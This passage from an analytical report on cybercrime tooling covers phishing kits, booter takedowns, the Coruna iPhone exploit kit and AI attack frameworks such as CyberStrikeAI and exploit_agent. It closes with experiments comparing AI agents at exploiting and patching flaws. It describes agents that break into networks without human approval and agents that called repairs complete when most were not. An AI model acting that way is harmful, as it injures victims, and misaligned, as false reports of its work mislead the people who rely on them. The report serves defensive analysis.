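The fingerprint works only as long as the kit's core takes a lot of work to rewrite. Stock and colleagues noted that other researchers had already rewritten ordinary programs automatically, changing the code's form but not its function, and that kit authors could use the same method. An AI model that can rewrite a kit's core and rerun the tests would make this easier, though a patch would still stop the kit.

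### Phishing kits and their authors

Phishing kit authors also reuse their work. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* sorts 2,245 kits collected from malicious websites by the functions that turn away scanners or scramble the code. Of these kits, 920 (41 percent) had at least one function for turning away unwanted visitors. Prolific authors kept the same habits from one kit to the next, and many deliberately signed their work.

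The researchers trained software to predict from a kit's structure whether it contained such functions. Training on a fifth of the kits worked almost as well as training on four-fifths, as one would expect if a few authors wrote most of them. But the software only had to tell one phishing kit from another, while a web host has the harder job of spotting a kit among millions of legitimate files.

A customer who buys a phishing kit often uploads all of it to a rented or hacked web server, so the hosting company can inspect the files before the first victim arrives. Few defenders against exploit kits had this advantage, because the code mostly stayed on the seller's own servers. Hosting companies probably lose it when a phishing service runs the pages for its customers.

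### Twenty-one hours

Patches don't help against phishing, so defenders have to find the fake page while people are still visiting it. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly defenders do this, working with a major financial company whose customers phishers often target. Many fake pages load pictures or other files from the real company's servers, or send victims on to the real site afterwards, so the company could see visits to pages it didn't control. Between October 2018 and September 2019, the researchers recorded 4.8 million visits by potential victims.

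The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Security organisations detected it almost nine hours after the first victim arrived, and by then about 63 percent of the victims had visited the page. Browsers then began to show warnings. Compared with before detection, visitors were about 72 percent as likely to lose their accounts after one hour and about 44 percent as likely after two. The warnings took about seven hours to reach full effect, and by then the page was less than a tenth as dangerous as it had been before detection.

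On average, the first visit that clearly didn't come from a customer took place about an hour before the first victim's, often from a country where the company had few customers. The researchers think these visits were phishers checking that the page worked. A company that could recognise them would have about an hour's warning before the first victim arrived, compared with the nine-hour delay that followed the first victim.

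Averages across phishing attacks don't describe the typical victim's experience, because the largest 10 percent of attacks accounted for 89 percent of the victims. One campaign stayed up for 259 days on a single hacked website and drew about 145,000 recorded visits from the company's known customers. Such campaigns used sophisticated kits that anyone could buy. Most phishing pages fail quickly, so a defence that only shortens the average attack may save few people.

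The method covered only about 39 percent of the known phishing sites imitating this company, and it would miss a page whose author had copied every file, as a careful author might. All the victims were customers of one company, and the data are seven years old.

Even when a fake page was detected late, there was sometimes still time to prevent fraud. At least 7.4 percent of the company's customers who were identified as visitors to a fake page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. The company could use that gap to secure visitors' accounts, and it protected tens of thousands of them during the study.

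Rented kits that relay a login to the real site, such as Tycoon 2FA, probably shorten that gap, because the criminal gets access while the victim is still online rather than collecting a password to use later. Oest and colleagues noted in 2020 that some kits could already relay logins. Relays have a weakness that older kits lacked, because their servers have to contact the real company for every victim. If hundreds of customers rent the same relay, the company sees hundreds of people apparently logging in from the same few places.

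### After an arrest

Russian police arrested Paunch in October 2013, and a court eventually sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony. Blackhole was not among the four leading kits that Stock and colleagues found ten months after the arrest. Angler produced 40,026 of their 58,856 kit pages, or 68 percent. In 2012 Blackhole had accounted for 29 percent of the domains that delivered such attacks. One share counts pages and the other counts domains, but the trade clearly hadn't broken up into small sellers.

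The arrest ended one product, and rivals that already had working exploits could take over its customers. The arrest may have affected new buyers for longer, if it led RuMarket's administrators to start vetting applicants. Vetting helps victims by keeping out novices, who gain most from a packaged attack, but it also makes the market harder for researchers and police to watch.

### Closing the rented denial-of-service sites

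The best measurements of a takedown concern *booters*, websites that let people with almost no skill knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic, for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters on December 14, 2022, and 13 more on May 5, 2023. Some of the researchers had helped the police test and rank the sites beforehand. The researchers also ran the warning page shown at the seized addresses, so they could count the customers who were still coming.

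Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of these had also lost an address in December, and their operators had become quicker at setting up a new one. Some operators gave customers extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

The customers were slower to return. Visits to the replacement sites were 80 to 90 percent below the old level, even though most of the sites had nearly the same name as before. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that reached the warning page did so through only one seized site, so many casual users probably knew of no other booter. Hardly any visitors hid their location, which is consistent with unskilled users.

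Attacks fell far less than visits did. Vu and colleagues compared four records of weekly attacks, none of which covers everything.

| Record | Before December 14 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot, another decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout's customers, for the type of attack booters mostly use | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own published counts | 55 million | 45 million |

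Attacks had recovered in all four records within about six weeks. The seizures in May had no clear effect in any of them. Even the December drop may overstate the effect of police action, because attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the records show a significant dip in 2021, when police had seized nothing.

If visits stayed low while attacks recovered, the remaining customers must have attacked more or gone elsewhere. Two booters that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, and the recovery came from smaller newcomers. Some booters sold their capacity to other sites through automated requests, and ten suppliers handled 97 percent of those requests at the seized addresses. Resellers who lose a supplier will look harder for a replacement than a teenager who wanted to disrupt one game will.

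Seizures can also spread a product to new operators. One booter operator who decided to quit advertised the source code for sale in March 2023, so a buyer could have run a working service without writing one.

Advertising had the longest measured effect on attacks of any police action. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search ads telling people who looked for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries rose, but the effect vanished soon after the ads stopped. During the later seizures, the agency set up fake booters that collected registrations and then showed a warning, but activity on them fell off after about a week.

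Other effects may last longer than the six weeks. Almost half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned, and forum users had largely stopped claiming that the services were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says it would be a win if booters changed from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. By that standard, the lost visitors matter more than the recovered attack counts, though the attack counts may matter more to victims.

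### Ransomware and phishing services

Police from several countries seized LockBit's servers in February 2024. The operators opened a new site within days and were still recruiting affiliates in early 2025, but their low entry fee suggests that they could no longer be choosy. Affiliates who left could join other groups, such as the newly started RansomHub.

The wider ransomware business continued. Verizon's 2026 report found ransomware in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Victims had become less willing to pay, with 69 percent refusing, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Distrust of the gangs after the police action may have contributed, but better backups may have too.

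A ransomware programme is harder to replace than a booter because affiliates need to trust the people who hold the decryption keys and, often, the money. A takedown that exposes the operators' records can damage that trust permanently. Phishing services are more like booters because their customers pay a flat fee, need little from the seller beyond a working page, and can switch to a rival for a few hundred dollars.

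The booter results suggest that phishing services such as RaccoonO365 would return within a day or two of a seizure. That is about as long as one or two average phishing campaigns last, so the interruption alone would spare few people. Losing customers would hurt the seller more. Someone who had just paid for 90 days of RaccoonO365 had reason to be angry and to pay the next seller for only ten days at a time. Shorter rentals would give sellers less money up front for new features and replacement servers.

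## Case reports: attack tools and AI agents that passed between users

When police seize a phishing service, its customers lose it at once, because it runs on the seller's servers. But someone with a complete copy of an attack tool can keep using it whatever happens to the author, and can pass it on. Investigators have traced a few tools from one user to the next, in several cases because an attacker had left a server open to the internet. Their reports include details missing from counts of flaws and alerts, such as who had the tool first and what the next user changed.

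### Coruna: one iPhone kit, three groups of users

Coruna is an exploit kit for iPhones. A phone has several layers of protection, so an attacker needs a chain of exploits. The first gets in through the web browser, and the later ones remove the remaining restrictions. Coruna contained 23 exploits that made up five complete chains, covering iOS versions from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), three groups used it during 2025.

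| When | Who used it | Whom they attacked | What Google obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | Carefully chosen targets | Parts of one chain |
| Summer | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites | Three of the exploits that start the chains |
| End of the year | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited their fake finance websites | The whole kit |

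Surveillance companies sell phone-hacking tools, mainly to governments. The UNC labels are Google's names for groups it has not fully identified.

The kit's developers probably did most of the testing. They wrote extensive comments in native English. They also built a program that identifies the phone's model and iOS version and loads the matching exploit, much as Blackhole did for browsers, so users didn't need to know which flaw applied to which phone. In one place the criminals put the debug version online, with every exploit readable and labelled with its internal code name, so they may not have known the product very well. Google learned the developers' name for the kit from that version.

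Someone else seems to have written the last stage of the criminals' attack. It searched the phone for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency accounts, and it could download modules aimed at 18 apps, nearly all cryptocurrency wallets. Google's researchers would not expect a surveillance company to write such a program. The program's log messages are in Chinese, and some look as if a language model wrote them. Blackhole's customers also supplied their own malware, so the division of labour had hardly changed in 13 years, although the exploits were far better.

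The five exploits that start the chains cover iOS 13 to 15.1.1, 15.2 to 15.5, 15.6 to 16.1.2, 16.2 to 16.5.1, and 16.6 to 17.2.1. Each range after the first begins with the version in which Apple fixed the flaw behind the previous exploit. Somebody seems to have maintained this product for years and replaced the starting exploit only when Apple broke it, which is roughly what the work-averse model predicts. But the ranges would look the same if the developers had assembled the set later from old exploits.

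The replacements stopped with iOS 17.3, which Apple released on January 22, 2024. Two exploits for later stages still worked on slightly newer versions, but attackers couldn't use them without a starting exploit that worked there too. Google first saw the newest starting exploit in use about 13 months after Apple's fix, and the criminals were still using it almost two years after the fix. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) points out that some of the flaws had been zero-days in earlier, unrelated campaigns, but Apple had patched all of them by the time Google saw Coruna use them.

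Each group was less careful than the one before. The first picked its targets, the second attacked selected visitors from one area, and the third attacked anyone with an iPhone. Axelrod and Iliev's timing model would predict this, since an attack on a patched flaw loses value every month whether or not anyone uses it. But the groups also had different goals, and thieves will attack more people than spies whether or not the flaws they exploit have been patched.

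Google does not know how the Coruna kit moved from one group to the next, but thinks the pattern suggests an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. One broker could also have sold the kit separately to all three groups, or an employee of the surveillance company could have taken a copy. The same code and exploits turned up each time, which is very strong evidence that the kit passed between users. The evidence that anyone resold it is much weaker, and nobody has published a price.

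Defenders learned about Coruna in stages. In the summer, Google worked with Ukraine's computer emergency team to clean the hacked websites. After obtaining the whole kit, Google added the malicious sites to the list that browsers use to warn visitors and published rules for recognising the code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then ordered federal agencies to patch three of the flaws. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that the phone security firm iVerify had found the kit independently and published its own analysis on the same day as Google.

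That day was March 3, 2026, more than a year after Google's first capture, and two more groups had used the kit by then. An earlier warning might have prevented some infections, but Google had only fragments of the kit until late 2025. The advice would also have been to install an update that was already a year old, and people who had ignored Apple's reminders since January 2024 were unlikely to install it because of a research blog.

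Two defences worked without anyone having to recognise the kit. It failed on current versions of iOS, and it stopped running on any phone in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often abuse. Neither defence takes away what the kit's users gained, and Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques that they can combine with newly discovered flaws. Even after a patch, buyers of a well-documented kit can learn from its code how to build new exploits.

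### CyberStrikeAI: free to copy

CyberStrikeAI is a free, open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. The user connects a language model, and AI agents then plan and carry out the attack. The project's page carried a warning to use the tool only on systems the user owned or had permission to test.

Attackers first used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm TrendAI found a server from another campaign, which had divided the work among 44 agents. The agents looked for weaknesses, checked whether they were real, and produced fake login pages in Japanese. They did this for at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least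 16 of them in Japan, and the platform wrote a report on each in the same format, with an index of the evidence.

These reports are better evidence than a seller's dashboard like MONST3R-AI's, because outsiders found them on a working attack server and could identify the organisations involved, though the evidence still comes from the tool itself. TrendAI described what happened to the 19 organisations as "validation activity", which is far less than a break-in at each. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported a clearer success. Attackers targeting schools and universities in Africa and Latin America used CyberStrikeAI after they had got in, and went on to take control of whole networks.

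TrendAI analysed two other servers along with this one. On the first, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan it and write tools. On the second, an experienced operator had used AI only to develop scripts, and had run at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator. Three servers are too few to show whether skilled attackers typically work without a packaged agent, as this one did.

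CyberStrikeAI is a borderline case under the strict definition of a validated attack agent. It is hard to say who tested it. Its developers presumably tried it on practice systems, and thousands of people could try it. By October 10 the project had 7,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than whether the tool works. The tool's design could also let it succeed on kinds of targets that nobody tried in advance, because an agent chooses its next step from what it finds.

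### Withdrawing a tool that people have already copied

ThreatBook, a security company based in China, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. On November 26 it discontinued the open-source version and removed it from GitHub. It said that attackers worldwide were increasingly using tools of this kind, and that only verified companies would get the new closed version. It also warned users to question the safety of any copies they found elsewhere. The warning is sensible, since anyone can hide malware in a copy, but it also suits ThreatBook, which now sells the alternative.

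By then people had made more than 1,300 forks, copies of the project that others can develop separately, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Independent forks remained online after the removal.

The developer of ARTEX, a similar tool, withdrew it from GitHub seven weeks earlier, on October 8, so its spread gives an idea of what happens next. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Every copy of ARTEX has the same small icon on its control page, which let researchers count the control pages visible on the internet. They found 8,427 between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Fewer than 10 new pages appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

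The same figures suggest that ARTEX was already spreading fast before its developer withdrew it, although the article treats this as a takedown that backfired. The researchers found 831 control pages before October 8. Unless ARTEX was more popular in June and July than in August, nearly all of these appeared in September and the first week of October, at around 150 a week. Growth from fewer than 10 a week to 150 and then to more than 1,000 looks like one continuous rise. The withdrawal didn't stop the spread, and the publicity may have helped it, but ARTEX might have spread just as far if its developer had done nothing.

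The count also overstates the number of attackers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a control page that moved to a new server was counted twice, and many of the addresses belonged to security researchers and professional testers. Half of the pages were reachable for eight days or less. The article reads like promotional material from Intezer, the security firm whose research it describes, and it advises readers to stop relying on the kind of defence that Intezer's competitors sell. But even if nine out of ten of the 4,200 pages online in the last week of the count were harmless, about 420 would remain, which is comparable to the number of customers of a successful exploit kit.

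Blackhole's author rented it to customers and encrypted the code to stop people copying it. The author of a free tool has no reason to stop it from spreading, and no way to do so. But defenders can read all of a free tool's code as soon as it appears, whereas Blackhole had been on sale for months before a copy leaked.

But reading the program helps defenders less than reading a kit would. Blackhole had to send its code to the victim's browser, where a security company could collect it. ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server, and the victim sees only what it does. The security firm ReversingLabs analysed 184 versions that operators had built from 11 forks, and found agents replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes. Rules based on behaviour can cover many versions at once, because several forks shared patterns such as trying passwords at perfectly regular intervals, which a person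 is unlikely to do. Operators can change these patterns easily once someone points them out, which was not true of Blackhole's exploits.

It is also not obvious when a tool like CyberStrikeAI would stop working. Coruna's exploit chains stopped working as Apple patched them, but CyberStrikeAI relies on weaknesses that its agents find in each network, such as an old program or a password nobody changed, and no single patch removes those. TrendAI's researchers wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", though attackers can now try thousands at once. A framework like CyberStrikeAI may even become more effective over time, since users can connect better models without the author's help.

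### What the agencies warned about

In the last week of November 2026, several governments issued warnings about these tools. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the first attacks it had seen in which an AI agent helped carry out the break-in. The attacks affected organisations and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The centre also said the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October. These agents are not necessarily malicious, so the figure doesn't measure attacks.

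Italy's national cybersecurity agency described one campaign in which attackers used a general-purpose agent program called DeepSeek Harness with an add-on for hacking. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, explains that one agent handed out tasks and reviewed the results while five others did the work, from gathering information to keeping access after a break-in. The agents worked in parallel without human help, compromised large numbers of systems within hours, and used the first machines they controlled to reach others that had no direct connection to the internet. The agency concluded that poorly organised attackers could now reach a scale that used to depend on skilled people.

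CISA published a defence guide a few days later, on December 1. It named ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and three similar frameworks, and reported numerous incidents involving federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA assessed that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations faster, but do not change their methods or the flaws they exploit. The guide therefore mostly repeats old advice about layered defences. Canada's government, which had found such activity on its own systems, said it might take some public websites offline while it installed patches.

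The agencies agree that speed and scale have changed more than technique. They seem less certain about how much skill attackers need. The Italian warning suggests that the tools already make up for inexperience, while Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are "still figuring out" how to run them. People on Russian-language forums ask for tutors or offer to work for free to learn. Both accounts can be true, since a tool may do most of the hacking and still be difficult to install and connect to a suitable model.

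Gray expects somebody to turn the free framework into a fully packaged product, sold as a hosted service that charges per use and handles the setup. Although the software is free, buyers would pay for a working installation, access to a model, and support. Defenders would also regain some of what they lost with free tools, because police can arrest a hosted service's operator and seize its servers.

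### Testing in private, and a zero-day that came too early

Case reports usually begin with an attack, so they reveal little about how attackers test their tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on May 11, is a partial exception, because Google can see some of what people do with its models. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published exploit code worked. Google thinks this would have been impractical without AI.

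Other attackers were experimenting with AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable systems, the kind that students use for practice. Google's researchers saw the two together and inferred that the attackers wanted to make AI-written attacks more reliable before using them, though a beginner learning to hack might have the same setup. If Google is right, these groups were testing their attacks as an exploit seller does before a sale, and a victim would never see the failed attempts. Lohn's model of learning attackers leaves out this kind of private practice.

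The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Several established criminal groups were working together and planned to use it on a large scale. It used a flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page to bypass two-factor authentication. The exploit required a valid username and password, so the groups would also have needed a supply of stolen logins.

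Google told the software's maker about the exploit and says it may have prevented the attack. In the worked example, defenders captured a copy only after about 100 attacks. Here they got one before the mass attack began, when a patch is most useful. Google did not say how it found the exploit, so we can't tell how often defenders could expect to be this lucky.

The evidence that AI was used is indirect but fairly convincing. The script contained an invented severity score for the flaw, unusually many explanatory comments, and detailed help menus. Google was confident that an AI model had helped, though it didn't think the model was its own. A help menu used to suggest that a program's author expected other people to use it. Language models add help menus without being asked, so part of packaging a tool now takes no effort, and investigators can no longer treat neat documentation as a sign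 that a tool was for sale.

### exploit_agent: from patch to attack without a person

As of September 2026, Google had seen no fully automatic attack system used against real targets. The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, described one called exploit_agent. Google's researchers had found it on a staging server that its operator had left exposed. Attackers use staging servers to store their tools and stolen files.

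The system connects several AI agents to language models, some from major companies and some running on the operator's own machines. Without anyone approving the steps, it compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit for the flaw, and launches it. People had studied patches this way for decades, but the work used to take a specialist.

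The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for several other jobs, including guessing passwords and removing backdoors that rival attackers had left on hacked websites. The configuration file had comments in Russian, with one labeling the AI model keys as being for the "exploit_agent pilot" (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

Russian comments in these files suggested to Google that the developers or operators spoke Russian, but Google did not name a group or a country. The victims' data also suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google concluded that the attackers had used language models to automate the whole sequence, from finding the flaw to getting into organisations. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, called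 it the first example "that we identified". Some headlines made the stronger claim that it was the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously told Information Age that the system was "set up" to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step. The difference between being set up to attempt break-ins and succeeding at them matters because the server also held ordinary password-guessing scripts, so a stolen file on it could have come from either those or the AI system. Google presumably had more evidence than a directory listing. But to estimate how often such a system succeeds, a forecaster would need the number of patches it studied, the number of exploits it wrote and the number that worked.

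The failure rate could well be high. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws on October 21, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits within days. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that most did not work and were probably AI-written. A system that launches each exploit as soon as it is written can tolerate many failures, because it tests the exploits directly on victims' servers. But each failed attempt leaves traces, and Google says that such frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity".

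Good exploits can also be made quickly. In late August attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before the company had a patch. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the announcement. Four days after the announcement, a campaign that probably also relied on language models began hitting what would be hundreds of organisations. In one, the attackers had full control of the network within minutes. Defenders had a working exploit about three days before the campaign, enough time to write a detection rule but not to get the patch onto most machines.

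Google's findings on exploit_agent, as reported, include no advert, no seller and no second group of users. On that evidence it is a private tool, not a validated attack agent. The word "pilot" suggests a trial, which could be a seller's test before offering the tool to others, but people also run pilots for themselves. Another comment told the reader to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds more like an AI coding assistant telling its user where to put them than a developer's note to a customer. If so, the operator may have built the system with AI and had no need to buy it.

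If that is what happened, defenders will have less to learn from shared products. Operators who each build their own system with an AI assistant will leave fewer common traces than customers of one seller do, although their systems may still share habits that come from the same underlying models. But exploit_agent produces attacks only for flaws that already have a patch, so defenders don't need to capture its exploits to know how to stop them. An organisation that installs patches within hours is mostly safe from it. Judging by Verizon's figures, few organisations patch anywhere near that fast.

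### Tools that nobody reports

A case report needs a victim, a captured file or a careless attacker. If a criminal pays for an AI agent that never breaks into anything, there is nothing to investigate, and the buyer is unlikely to publish a complaint outside a closed forum. The PHP exploits are a rare case where outsiders could see the failures, which far outnumbered the successes. Judging AI attack tools by CyberStrikeAI and exploit_agent therefore risks overstating how often such tools work.

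Successful tools can also go unreported if their users are careful. TrendAI's three cases and exploit_agent were all discovered through exposed servers, so they involve operators who made a basic mistake. The frameworks may look noisy partly because these reports miss quieter attackers. Coruna's developers were far more skilled, and Google obtained the whole kit only after it had reached users who put the debug version online.

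It is especially hard to tell whether a tool is shared. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing each group that uses a tool. If three groups used it, investigators would notice at least one of them about 66 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if only one group did, so shared tools are more likely to become known. But they would notice two or more of the three groups only about 22 percent of the time. In about two-thirds of the cases where they discovered such a shared tool, they would know of only one group using it, and the tool would look private. The same problem applies to exploit_agent, which Google found on one server.

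Several reports of the same attacks can also look like independent evidence. The Italian, Swiss and American warnings came within about a week of each other and name mostly the same frameworks. Some of the incidents behind them may belong to the same campaigns. Each warning prompts other agencies to look for the same traces, so five agencies reporting AI-assisted attacks in one week doesn't mean such attacks rose fivefold.

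A case report can show which tool an attacker used but rarely what the attacker would have done without it. In the worked example, selling a tool to 200 buyers reduced the number of attacks only if about a quarter of the buyers could have built their own. The experienced operator in TrendAI's report clearly could have built one. The people asking for tutors on Russian-language forums probably couldn't, and some of them may never attack anyone. Nobody has counted how many of ARTEX's users belong in each group.

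## Experiments: how well AI agents attack and repair, and what one captured attack teaches

Researchers can make the comparison that case reports rarely allow, because they decide who gets which tool. They give one AI agent a vulnerable program to break into and another the same program to repair. Both work on the same flaw, so neither can do better just by getting an easier one.

A repair has to pass more tests than an attack does. It must stop the original attack and other attacks on the same flaw, and the program must still do its job. Security tests alone aren't enough, because a program that no longer runs would pass them all. The flaw should also be new to the agents, because an old flaw and its official fix may have been in a language model's training data.

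### The same flaws for attacker and defender

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, came closest to this design. They set up five software environments. Four contained flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had privately reported that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they built for the study. Seven AI systems tried both attack and repair, with a three-hour limit per task. Grading programs scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

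Repair scores were higher in two environments, by 0.17 and 0.06 on average. Attack scores were higher in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52, and in two of those no system got any credit for a repair. The direction also changed from one AI system to another:

| System | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
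| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's cyber-access programme | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Every system was poor at repair, but attack scores varied greatly, so whether a system looks better at attacking or repairing depends mostly on how well it attacks. The strong attackers include GLM-5.3, from the open-weight family that a reseller was advertising to criminals.

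The attack and repair columns use different scales, so a system that scores 0.6 for attack and 0.2 for repair isn't three times as good at attacking as at repairing. The researchers also chose software they knew well, and five environments can't represent software in general. Repair scored higher in two further collections of tasks, both about weaknesses in cryptography. The experiment measured what agents do alone, which may differ from how much they help a person.

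For a larger sample, the researchers tested three systems on 209 publicly known memory errors, which are mistakes in how a program stores and reads its data. A repair counted as a success if the patched program compiled and showed no sign of the original attack, an easier standard than in the private environments.

| System | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
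| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two of the three systems were better at attack than at repair. The third, GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better at repair, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Some types of flaw were much harder to repair than to exploit. For example, Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 programs that kept using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11.

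Agents may also score higher on public flaws than they would on flaws nobody has described yet, if they have already read the official fixes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' patches for known flaws with the official patches and found that about a quarter were nearly the same.

### When someone attacks the repair

In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues let an attacking and a repairing agent take turns on the same software. The attacker could read each patch and look for a way around it, and the repairer could see the attacker's exploits. The repairer moved first and submitted new code in 117 rounds, of which the attacker won 115.

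The attacker also won if the repair didn't compile or broke the program, so this result doesn't show that it got past 115 sound patches. The model in these rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a weak attacker in the main comparison, so I wouldn't credit it with 115 clever break-ins. The researchers reviewed only five rounds closely enough to establish the state of the patch.

The rounds also continued earlier sessions, so they are not 117 separate trials. In at least one round, though, the patch did stop the original exploit, and the attacker read the patch and got in again.

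Another count from the same study avoids the problem of broken patches. After the original exploit stopped working, the researchers tried others, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods, or 18 percent. Some of these tests ran before the repairer had finished, so the figure for finished patches could be lower.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes an exploit from a description of a flaw, patches the program, and then attacks the patched program. It adds each new working exploit to the list that the next patch must block. Across 101 known flaws, the system found a different working exploit in 41 percent of runs after the patch had stopped the original.

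The researchers kept a set of attacks hidden from the system for the final test. When an agent patched each flaw only once, its patches blocked 78.1 percent of the hidden attacks that the official fix also stops. Repeated rounds of attack and repair raised this to 84.7 percent, so about 30 percent fewer of these attacks got through. The share blocked rose more for attacks that got past the official fix, from 42.1 to 62.5 percent.

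Human developers also patch too narrowly. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its own folder. The check they added stopped the reported attack but missed a close variant, which they fixed more than nine years later.

A patch can also fail by blocking legitimate use. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 repairs, choosing flaws where the program crashes somewhere other than where the mistake is. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the code so that an agent couldn't just repeat the official patch. The three best agents stopped the original attack more than 97 percent of the time. Their success rate fell to between 75 and 82 percent when the researchers tried several attacks on each flaw, and to about 50 percent when the program also had to behave normally. Agents often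 added a check at the point of the crash without fixing the underlying mistake.

The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for these tests. In the private environments, agents described 12 graded repairs as complete, but nine of them earned less than full credit.

### The 2025 results, when defence seemed to lead

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws from 25 real open-source systems, each of which had earned the people who reported it a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. An agent received a description of a flaw and had to exploit it or patch it. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete somebody else's project. The attacking agent had to delete such a project. The repairing agent succeeded if the same deletion then failed and Lunary still passed its ordinary tests.

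OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, patched 90 percent of the flaws but exploited only 47.5 or 32.5 percent, depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. Five simpler agents that the researchers built were not clearly better at either task. Some of the gap may reflect the products rather than the difficulty of the work, because coding agents come with tools for editing code. Zhang and colleagues also report that Codex CLI refused on safety grounds 11.2 percent of the time.

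BountyBench tested each patch against only one exploit, a limit the researchers acknowledged. In PatchBench, testing against only the original attack inflated the agents' scores by a factor of 1.83 on average. If the same factor applied to BountyBench, a patch score of 90 percent would fall to 49 percent, about the same as Codex CLI's better exploit score. The true inflation was probably smaller, since BountyBench also checked that the software still worked.

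Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set agents against each other in 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Each side had 15 minutes to attack a vulnerable machine while defending an identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders patched a flaw 54.3 percent of the time, and attackers got in 28.3 percent.

The defenders' lead disappeared when they also had to keep the service running. They patched a flaw and kept the service up in only 23.9 percent of cases, and in 15.2 percent they also kept the attacker out. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something else. Neither percentage differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, but with only 46 attempts on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

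### Newer models

Recent models have improved more at attack than at repair. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more of the 209 attacks on memory errors than GPT-5.3-Codex did, but in only three more repairs. It could have improved more at repair, since it still failed to repair 31 of the flaws.

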